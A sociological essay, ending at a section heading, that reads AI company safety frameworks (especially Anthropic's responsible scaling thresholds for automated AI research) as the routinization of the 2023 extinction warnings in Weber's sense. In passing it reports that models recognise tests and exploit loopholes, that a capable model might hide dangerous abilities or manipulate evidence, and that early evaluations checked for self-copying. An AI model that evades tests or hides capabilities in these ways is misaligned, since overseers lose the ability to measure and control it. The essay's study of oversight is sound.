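# Company safety frameworks and government AI safety institutes as rule-bound forms of concern about AI risk

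## Weber's theory of authority and the warnings that preceded the rules

Since 2023 the leading developers of artificial intelligence have published safety frameworks, policies in which each company states how it will manage catastrophic risk from its own models. Several governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and some legislatures have written parts of this work into law. The frameworks and institutes began to appear within months of a run of public warnings that AI might escape human control or kill everyone. They cover much of the same subject matter, but the warnings came from particular people who asked others to believe them, while a framework consists of definitions, test procedures, job titles and sign-offs.

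The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wrote the classic account of how authority passes from exceptional people to rules and offices. He argued that a movement begun by such a person lasts only if it acquires rules, positions and a regular income, and that its character changes as it does so. Codification, the turning of a warning about AI into written rules, tests and duties, seems to fit this account, but whether it does depends on what Weber meant by his terms, which are narrower than in everyday use, and on what people said in the spring of 2023.

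### Three grounds for obedience

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English edition of part of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) asked why people obey. He thought that habit, affection and advantage all play a part, but that a durable system of authority also needs people to believe it is legitimate. He therefore sorted systems of authority by how they claim legitimacy. Under legal authority, usually called legal-rational, people obey an impersonal order of enacted rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief whose position custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey a leader because they trust that person's revelation, heroism or exemplary character. These are ideal types, or deliberately sharpened concepts, and Weber expected real cases to mix them.

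Weber took the word charisma, "gift of grace", from the vocabulary of early Christianity. It means a quality for which followers set someone apart from ordinary people and treat that person as a leader. The definition depends only on how followers regard the person. Weber put the great prophets in the same class as Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, whom he half suspected of being a swindler, and Kurt Eisner, an intellectual who led a revolutionary government in Bavaria. Calling a warning about AI charismatic therefore describes how it got people to listen, without implying anything about whether it is true.

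A charismatic following has no officials, careers, salaries or fixed jurisdictions. The leader calls disciples, lays new obligations on them and judges each case afresh. The group lives on gifts or booty and looks down on regular earning. It needs proof of the leader's charisma, originally a miracle, and a leader who goes too long without success is likely to lose the following.

In *The Sociology of Religion*, Weber defined a prophet as a purely individual bearer of charisma who proclaims a religious doctrine or divine commandment by virtue of a mission. Unlike priests, who hold authority through office in a sacred tradition, prophets hold it through a personal call. They take no regular fee and seldom come from the priesthood. Weber called prophets ethical if they demand obedience to a god's will, as Muhammad did, and exemplary if they teach a way of life by living it themselves, as the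 Buddha did. Both kinds give their followers a unified view of the world to which their conduct must conform.

Weber defined prophets narrowly, however. He excluded philosophers, social reformers and founders of schools, even those who closely resemble prophets, because they do not proclaim a truth of salvation through personal revelation. By that criterion, nobody who warned about AI in 2023 was a prophet. They offered arguments that anyone could inspect and reject. "Prophetic" fits them only by analogy, in their sense of mission, urgent public preaching and demand for changed conduct. "Charismatic" is the safer word, since Weber also applied it to intellectuals and demagogues who claimed no divine authority.

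### Why charisma becomes routine or disappears

Weber wrote that pure charisma exists "only in the process of originating". It cannot stay as it is, and he called the change it undergoes routinization. Followers want the community to continue. The leader's staff want this even more, on terms that allow them a family, a secure position and an income. A small circle will live on enthusiasm and gifts, but most disciples will sooner or later make their living from their calling, and Weber thought a movement that could not provide for this would fall apart.

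The leader's death or departure usually forces the group to find a successor. Weber listed the ways groups have done this: a search for someone who bears the right signs, an oracle, the leader's own choice, the staff's choice, heredity, and ritual. Ritual matters most for the shift to rules because it separates the gift from the person. In the early church, the power to absolve people of mortal sins belonged to individual martyrs and ascetics who had earned it by how they lived. It later belonged to the office of bishop or priest, so an unimpressive priest had as much of it as a saintly one. Such transfers caused conflict for centuries, as believers with a personal call challenged officeholders.

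During routinization, the group settles succession, sets conditions for entry, introduces training and tests, and replaces gifts with regular funds. The resulting order may be traditional, legal-rational or a combination, and Weber observed that when a mission turned into an office, the office was more often patrimonial than bureaucratic. Under patrimonial rule, the staff serve a chief personally, and the chief keeps an area of discretion that rules don't limit. A technology company founder who can rewrite a safety policy at will is closer to a patrimonial chief than to an official, even if the policy is long.

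### The marks of legal-rational order

In Weber's account, members of a legal-rational order recognise a consistent body of abstract rules that someone has deliberately enacted. Each office has a defined jurisdiction, with set duties, the powers to carry them out and stated means of compulsion. Officials do not own their offices, and members owe obedience to the order, not to officials as individuals. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and those below can appeal. Officials qualify through specialised training, draw a salary and follow a career. They record decisions in writing, even those reached through discussion, and these files and a continuous staff make up the modern office.

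Bureaucracy does not require a state, and Weber also found it in hospitals, armies, political parties, the Catholic Church and large capitalist firms. He thought it was more precise and reliable than any other form of administration, with more calculable results. He attributed these advantages to knowledge, both technical training and the facts that officials accumulate on the job.

Weber thought the top of a bureaucracy was never purely bureaucratic. In his view, the managing director of a large company is an official only in form, and an entrepreneur possesses the position much as a monarch possesses a throne. He therefore thought one always had to ask who controls the bureaucracy.

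The rules themselves pose a different difficulty. In *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, Kalberg (1980) distinguished four meanings in Weber's scattered uses of the word "rational", two of which matter for rules about AI. Formal rationality means calculating by universal rules, "without regard to persons". Substantive rationality means ordering action by a set of values and judging the results against those values.

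A speed limit of 30 miles an hour outside a school shows the difference. The rule is formally rational because a camera measures every car and every driver above the limit gets a fine, whoever they are. The council adopted the limit to protect children, but it serves that purpose unevenly. A driver who passes at 29 on sheet ice as the children come out has broken no rule, while one who passes at 34 at dawn on a Sunday in August gets a fine. A constable with orders to stop dangerous drivers might catch the first and spare the second, but the constable's moods and friendships would then affect the decision. Weber did not think better drafting could remove this tension. He noted that officials who care about people's welfare tend to express that care in more regulations, which other officials then apply just as formalistically. Talcott Parsons added in his introduction to Weber's book that such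 formalism can offend a population's sense of justice and so hold back legal-rational authority itself.

Kalberg also stressed that Weber recognised no neutral list of substantively rational ends, because an action is rational or irrational only from the standpoint of some value. So anyone who says a safety framework is followed to the letter but misses its purpose has to state what that purpose is and whose it is. A person who fears human extinction, a person who fears biased lending software and a shareholder will judge the same rule differently.

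### The warnings of spring 2023

Warnings about AI are much older than 2023. In 2014, Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a machine far more capable than people might destroy them. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave such claims a mass audience, and three texts published within about ten weeks in spring 2023 brought them into politics.

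In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had written about the danger from AI for about two decades, replied in TIME that six months was far too little and that governments should shut the work down. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

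Each of the three contains a different claim about catastrophe. As Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount, the signatories of the March letter asked whether society should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They also asked about propaganda and the loss of jobs, which are dangers on a different scale. Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent machine under present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. The May statement gives neither a mechanism nor a probability.

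A second element is the claim to see what others miss, on which the texts differ most. Yudkowsky came nearest to Weber's charismatic type. He held no university post or public office, and he asked readers to trust a judgement that he said most of the world did not yet share. The signatories of the March letter argued instead that no one, including the makers of the new systems, could reliably understand or control them. The May statement relied on the standing of its signatories, and its sponsors wanted the public to know how many experts were worried. Weber described bureaucratic administration as control on the basis of knowledge, and a list of professors and chief executives appeals to a similar kind of authority. By the end of May 2023, before any company had published a framework, the warning had already moved some way from personal insight towards certified expertise.

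The third element, the demand to stop, weakened over the same ten weeks. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and he was prepared to see states bomb a data centre that violated the moratorium. The March signatories wanted a temporary halt, imposed by governments if the laboratories would not agree to one. The May statement contains no call for a halt, which is part of the reason people who were then building the systems could sign it. No general pause took place in 2023.

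The people who gave the charismatic warnings asked for rules from the start. The March signatories used a named model as a marker above which work should stop, and they called for shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators. Yudkowsky, whose demand was the most absolute, proposed a ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use in training, an impersonal numerical limit that officials could administer. They also wanted the rules to serve a purpose, and it is harder to trace what became of that purpose.

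If people ignore a correct warning of extinction, no one survives to credit the warner, and if they heed it, nothing happens to prove it correct. Followers therefore have to look for other signs, and they found them in the progress of the technology. The Anchorage Daily News described in July 2023 how Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, at first found it hard to believe that AI could eradicate humanity, and how the advances of 2022 then made the warnings seem prescient. Each stronger model could be taken as confirmation in this way, even though a stronger model is not in itself evidence that machines will turn on people. The warning was therefore unlikely to fade for lack of proof. If the movement had reason to become routine, that reason was its members' need for positions and income and the practical needs of administration.

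Those needs were visible early. According to the same report, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on bringing people into the field. About 20 campuses in the United States and Europe had AI safety clubs, many led by students on fellowships that paid up to $80,000 a year plus money for health insurance. Weber counted large gifts, even from foundations, among the charismatic ways of supporting a movement, but a stipend with health insurance belongs to everyday life. Stanford planned a course on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, taught by a postdoctoral fellow instead of students or outside experts. Before most companies had written any rules, the people who gave the warnings had begun the regular training and recruitment that Weber expected.

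### What others have made of charisma and religion

Agar and Vilaça's *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* applies Max Weber's concept of charisma to the danger itself, extending it from people to events. Their main example is Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, whose charisma they think interferes with sober judgement of future risks. They also draw on a separate finding by the psychologist Elke Weber that people have a finite pool of worry. They argue that too much worry about Skynet leaves too little for climate change, which lacks Skynet's charisma.

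Applying Weber's concept of charisma to dangers explains why some of them hold attention, but it drops two features of his concept. Weber's charisma is a relation between a leader and followers who feel a duty to obey, and no one feels that duty toward a film villain. Weber also used the term without judging a leader's merit, whereas Agar and Vilaça treat charisma as a source of error. Even if Skynet distorts people's judgement, that does not show whether the May signatories were wrong.

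Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of law and religion, takes his definition of religion from American courts rather than from Weber. In *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, 2025), he applies a three-part judicial test to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and to the overlapping circle of self-described rationalists. The test asks whether a set of beliefs addresses ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as ritual or clergy. May finds the first two criteria satisfied and concedes that the third is the hardest to meet, though he points to pledges to give away a tenth of one's income. He concludes that policymakers should listen to these groups as they listen to Quakers or Catholic bioethicists, keeping in mind the beliefs behind the advice.

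His warning about one community staffing the companies, the universities and the policy meetings is serious whether or not the label fits. The label itself proves less, because a test broad enough to include simulation theory and tithing can describe a community without showing where any particular claim about AI came from. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after careers in computer science. Bareis and colleagues examined the claims more directly, reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold assertions with thin support and a habit of treating AI as if it were a person. Their criticism is about the evidence, so it would apply whatever kind of authority the warnings had.

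These works connect Weber, or religion, to the fear of AI. The claim that charismatic warnings became company thresholds and government institutes through routinization is an inference from Weber's theory and does not rest on any of these works. The same is true of the division of the warnings into three elements and the comparison of company founders with patrimonial chiefs.

### The reading and five tests of it

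On this reading, safety frameworks and safety institutes are the routinized form of the 2023 warnings. Authority passed from people with a reputation for unusual insight to rules, and to officials who need no such reputation. If Weber is right, the content of the warnings changed too. An administration could turn the claim about catastrophe into a list of defined dangers, and replace the claim to special insight with a test that any trained person can run. It is less clear what it could do with a demand to stop.

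Five questions, taken from Weber's marks of legal-rational order, show how far the passage has gone in a given case.

1. Is there a written rule? A chief executive's promise in an interview does not count, and neither does a principle too vague to break.
2. Is there an impersonal trigger? Some stated event or measurement should set the rule in motion, whoever is in charge and whatever that person feels about the model.
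3. Is there an office? Someone should hold the duty by virtue of a position with defined powers, and the duty should survive that person's departure.
4. Is there a record? Decisions should leave documents from which another person could reconstruct what happened and why.
5. Can someone other than the rule's author enforce it?

The fifth question goes beyond Weber. He counted a private firm as a full case of bureaucracy and accepted that some administrative organs have no powers of compulsion. But he also held that in a legal order the person who gives commands is subject to the rules. When a company writes and interprets its own policy, and may amend it when it becomes inconvenient, it is hard to tell whether the company is bound by the policy or follows it out of goodwill. Enforcement by an outside body is the clearest evidence that the company is bound.

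An arrangement that has documents, staff and files but fails the tests for trigger and enforcement would still be routinized in Weber's sense. It would be patrimonial, with written rules that leave the decisions to the chief's discretion. Passing all five tests shows only that an arrangement is formally rational. The speed camera also passes all five, but it may or may not make the children safer.

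### Three rival explanations

Rules about AI might have taken their current form without developing out of charismatic authority. The simplest alternative is that engineers borrowed them from other hazardous fields. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have long had to show regulators that their systems are safe. After the Piper Alpha oil platform fire killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its stated use. Biological laboratories match their containment to the danger of the organism. A competent engineer asked in 2023 to manage a hazardous technology would have used these methods even if Yudkowsky had never written anything. If borrowing fully explains the frameworks, they should closely resemble the older methods, including in their reliance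 on measured failure rates. The transfer is difficult because, as Bareis and colleagues point out, the usual formula multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, and there is no agreed probability for human extinction.

Corporate self-protection is another possible explanation. A company that publishes its own rules may hope to forestall stricter ones from government, reassure customers and have something to show a court. Some critics regard talk of extinction itself as a form of self-protection. May, in Canopy Forum, cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for the view that the language of AI safety helps its users evade accountability, and Gebru has long argued that it draws attention away from harms already occurring. If this explanation is right, companies should prefer triggers that rarely fire, keep the power of amendment for themselves and loosen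 a rule once it threatens revenue. Weber's theory allows for some of this, since he gave the material interests of the staff a large part in routinization and thought that officials cling to formal rules partly for their own security. But if every selfish motive counts as routinization, no evidence could count against the Weberian reading. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a rule would cost a company a great deal of money and only the original warning gives it a reason to comply. If the company then holds back a profitable model, self-protection alone is a poor explanation, unless a lawsuit or a scandal would have cost it more.

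National security offers a third explanation. Governments already had agencies, budgets and classified expertise for biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on computer networks, and they may have adopted only the parts of the warnings that fitted this existing work. If so, the rules should cover the dangers that security agencies recognise, the institutes should shift towards work on foreign adversaries, and more of their findings should stay secret. The secrecy would fit Weber's account of bureaucracy, since he thought official secrets were typical of bureaucracies and a product of their striving for power. But routinization implies some continuity with the original mission, in the people who hold the offices or in the ends they serve. If a government institute employs nobody from the movement that gave the warnings and tests only for dangers that its defence ministry already tracked,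 then the state has put its old rules to a new use, and Weber's theory of charisma explains little about the result.

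## How a warning becomes a capability threshold

Companies turn the claim that AI may kill everyone into rules by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards should apply. A threshold gives a safety framework an impersonal trigger, which officials need because they cannot administer a general warning.

The warning about self-improving machines is a good example of how a warning becomes a threshold, because it is old and Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for it four times since 2024. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would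 leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

### From a feared outcome to a decision

Nobody can test a model for an intelligence explosion in advance, because a positive result would mean the explosion was already under way. A framework therefore needs a threat model, which describes a path from a model's ability to a specific harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a path that runs through AI research. Models that could do the work of large, first-rate research teams might speed up AI so much that every other danger on the company's list, such as help with biological weapons, would develop very quickly. Rapid progress in robotics, energy or weapons could also upset the balance of power between states. Good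 wrote of a machine that would leave humanity in general behind, while the concern in this threat model is that AI would outpace the people who design safeguards and run governments.

Runaway AI progress requires machines that can do AI research. A model that cannot design and run an experiment poses no danger of this kind, even if it writes good sonnets and passes law exams. Developers can therefore rule out this route to harm when a model lacks the ability, whatever its inclinations. This is why the frameworks deal mostly with models' capabilities and much less with their inclinations.

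"Can do AI research" is still too loose for a rule, because models have helped with parts of the work for years. The company has to pick a level that a model has either reached or not reached. One level Anthropic picked in 2025 was the complete automation of a junior researcher's job. It also needed tests that gave warning below the chosen level, since models improve between tests and testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic's first policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering the warning could then increase its effective compute fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous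 level.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year its staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that existing techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add. Bridge engineers can state a safety factor because other engineers have loaded beams until they broke, but there is no similar body of results for models.

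Reaching the threshold should trigger a required safeguard, such as stronger protection against theft of the model or closer monitoring of its use inside the company. Someone has to decide whether the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold, whether the safeguard is good enough, and whether to carry on. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions.

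These steps together make an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated threshold. Its attraction is that it doesn't require an agreed probability of disaster, which nobody has been able to supply. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and a person who puts it at one in two can both promise to secure any model that can run a research laboratory. They may still disagree about which threat models to write down at the start and what a test result means at the end. People have to judge both, and only the steps in between are calculable in Weber's sense.

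### Who built the form and who adopted it

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from ARC Evals, a small group in Berkeley, California, that tested models for dangerous abilities and renamed itself METR at the end of 2023. In such a policy, a developer states how capable a model it can handle with its present protections and what would make it stop until the protections improve. ARC Evals began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI to work on keeping AI under human control. In early 2023, ARC Evals staff tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether the models could copy themselves to new machines and get the money to keep running. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals followed a week later with a general account of what a good one should contain.

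OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December. Under the draft, its staff would grade each model from low to critical in four areas, including autonomy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company called its thresholds critical capability levels and aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish their own frameworks. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it could reduce that risk.

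In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, last updated in March 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, which makes twelve in all. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives the number twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. In a foreword to that report, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used the frameworks' vocabulary, naming dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments among the practical approaches to reducing serious failures.

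Whether "routinization" is the right word depends partly on who wrote the frameworks. The people who devised the form belonged to the circle that had been giving the warnings. Holden Karnofsky, who according to Williams and Freund led the development of the third version of Anthropic's framework, had earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded much of the movement's recruitment. At Anthropic, then, there was continuity of people and of declared purpose. Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, published frameworks in early 2025 because they had promised to, and they adopted a form that others had already developed, so imitation explains their frameworks about as well as Weber's idea of routinization does.

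The companies also agreed on the form of a threshold without settling the numbers. In the second version of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI set its critical level for self-improvement at a model that could do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or one that could, for several months, produce each new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of the pace. Neither figure is based on an accepted measurement of what pace is too fast.

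### What AI Safety Levels took from the laboratory

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American government's four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and it requires little more than a sink and basic hygiene. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and staff work in sealed suits or at sealed cabinets, in rooms with their own filtered air. A laboratory must have containment that matches the hazard in place before the organism arrives.

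Anthropic adopted the graded scale and the order of events. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which could provide some dangerous information but little that a search engine could not. ASL-3 covered systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to develop the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model.

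The comparison is imperfect because developers learn about hazards later than microbiologists do. A microbiologist usually knows what an organism can do before it enters the building, from the patients and animals it has already infected. A developer finds out what a model can do after training it, when any hazard is already on the company's computers. Microbiologists also have outside bodies to classify organisms and a long record of laboratory accidents to learn from, while Anthropic classifies its own models and has no past AI catastrophe to help it calibrate the scale.

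Anthropic has since moved away from the scale in stages. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and stopped applying the term to models. This brought the term closer to the biosafety levels it was based on, which describe laboratories, while biologists sort organisms separately into risk groups. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level in advance, because models did not develop dangerous abilities in groups that matched the levels. Since February 2026 it has used ASLs only to describe safeguards that already exist. For more capable models, it now prefers to state what kind of argument a developer should make, because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid".

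This looks a good deal like the safety case that Britain demanded of oil platforms after Piper Alpha. That supports the rival explanation, that engineers simply borrowed their methods from other hazardous fields. A method from biology fitted badly, so the company adopted one closer to offshore engineering. The change made compliance less calculable, because an inspector can check whether a laboratory has an airlock, but whether an argument is strong depends on who reads it. Anthropic concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. For an oil platform, a regulator reads the safety case and can reject it.

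### Five wordings of one threshold

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold for self-improvement. The closest was "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to survive and spread without human help, which the company tested with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

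In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling means growth in effective compute. An advantage of the lower level was that any research manager could picture it.

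On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the two thresholds with one, which a model would reach if it could make two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously defined the higher threshold this way. The company also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case, when a model reached the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

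Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models came up to it, which is what the corporate self-protection explanation predicts. Anthropic says that thresholds with very burdensome consequences gave it a reason not to declare them crossed, which could mislead the public, and that it preferred frank reports to promises it might not keep. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to find that reasoning largely persuasive. The timing doesn't show which motive Anthropic had, because a company acting on either would have made the change when the old threshold began to matter.

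Readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" in the new sentence could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1 and stated that it meant the pace of progress. It called this a clarification, and the earlier text supports that claim, since "effective scaling" had always described a pace. Still, this reading sets a threshold that is harder for a model to reach than the other reading would.

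Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, is longer again. Anthropic will now regard the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also regard the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance at double two earlier or expected rates: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before such help became significant. For this second condition, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

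A case that Anthropic excluded in July shows how specific the threshold has become. Suppose good ideas grow scarcer, so that without AI, progress would slow to half its old pace, and AI tools bring it back to the old pace. The tools have then doubled the pace compared with a world without them. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace is level and may well stay level. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, so the 2026 wording is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than the earlier junior researcher threshold was.

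Yet the wording now describes a company's rate of progress rather than a model. Testers can give a model a junior researcher's tasks in an afternoon and mark the results, but the rate of progress depends on the whole company's work over many months, and outsiders can see only part of that work. Anthropic itself writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the companies closely, noticed that the definitions had grown from simple statements into detailed ones. His discussion in *Anthropic Risk Report* appears under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal".

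### Pace and productivity

The April clarification may look like a quibble, but it moves the line a long way. Researchers need their own labour, and they need computing power on which to run experiments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two matter equally, so that

pace of progress = √(labour × compute).

If every researcher becomes twice as productive and the supply of compute stays the same, the pace rises only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, because researchers still share the same chips. Doubling the pace requires labour to become four times as productive, since √4 = 2.

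The result depends on the weights. If labour counts for 70 per cent of the mix and compute for 30, doubling productivity raises the pace about 1.6 times, and doubling the pace requires productivity to rise about 2.7 times. With the weights reversed, doubling productivity raises the pace only 1.2 times, and doubling the pace requires a tenfold rise in productivity. No one has measured the weights well enough to choose between these figures.

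A worked example in the policy makes the requirement even more demanding. Anthropic imagines a baseline year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of improvement in one. Under the equal weights above, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes a ninefold gain in labour.

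In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates that doubling overall progress requires a gain in labour of roughly four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI's help must keep growing to maintain that pace. She calls this very uncertain. She also reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain from internal models at about twelve times.

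People are poor judges of their own speed, so that last figure is weak evidence, but it does show how much the wording mattered. A reported twelvefold gain would be six times the threshold under the productivity reading, but would put the company somewhere close to the threshold under the pace reading. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold pace of 2025 would require at least a 25-fold gain in labour.

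### Where current models stand

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered February to July, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in that rating than before because the models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

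METR, which saw the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

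The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful on its own. METR also studied Anthropic's research more widely that autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the study's central estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to settle whether the threshold has been met, so anyone who has to decide is making a judgement, even though the rule contains a number.

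In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This measures a share of the work, so it bears mainly on whether models could replace the research staff. By that standard they had some way to go, but the speed of the rise matters more than the level. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that, once models reach this threshold, developers examine the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

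In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, but said its newest released model had not met it.

### What the translation gains and loses

A threshold makes a claim about AI risk specific enough to be publicly shown wrong. Good's 1965 warning of an intelligence explosion was not precise enough for a single test to refute it, or for a reader to object that it was ambiguous between pace and productivity. Anthropic's readers made that objection to its threshold, and the company changed the text. METR's reviewers used the company's own figures and reached a less reassuring result. Several days before Anthropic declared the threshold met, Cotra argued from the published rule that the company had already crossed it. These critics needed the rule and some data rather than a reputation for unusual insight, which is close to what Weber meant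 by control on the basis of knowledge.

Some new rules also make sense only if someone can measure the pace of AI development. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

However, outsiders can check the claim only as far as the company lets them see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The reason is respectable, since a company worried about a race has good cause not to publish evidence that could speed it up. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR, whose standing rests on its expertise and on access that Anthropic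 grants.

The tests are becoming less informative. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's tests of research ability, and the company relied largely on a survey of sixteen employees instead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The procedure was supposed to make personal impressions unnecessary, but when a test can no longer distinguish between levels of ability, the decision goes back to people whom others have to trust. These people are now salaried specialists, and they answer a narrower question than Yudkowsky did.

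Some dangers have no measurable precursor, so a threshold cannot represent them. Yudkowsky's warning is the hardest case. If a machine clever enough to be dangerous is also clever enough to hide it, the most dangerous model could score as low as a harmless one. This is no longer wholly speculative. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Thresholds can also miss slow harms. People might hand over one decision after another to machines that are each only slightly better than the last, without any single model crossing a line. And when the signatories of the March 2023 letter asked whether anyone should build minds that might replace people, no test result could answer them, because their question was not about a level of ability.

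Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply to part of this that machines can cause a catastrophe only by doing something they are capable of. A threshold for automated research can then serve as a catch-all, set at the point where unforeseen dangers would begin to appear faster than people could study them. Anthropic's threat model works this way, since it covers the other dangers on the list "and more". But a catch-all protects people only if the signal comes early, and a rate of progress shows up in the data after the research that produced it. In its stock market filing of October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, as Zinner noticed, the company amended the sentence to add that this had already happened.

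## Which dangers the rules kept and which they left out

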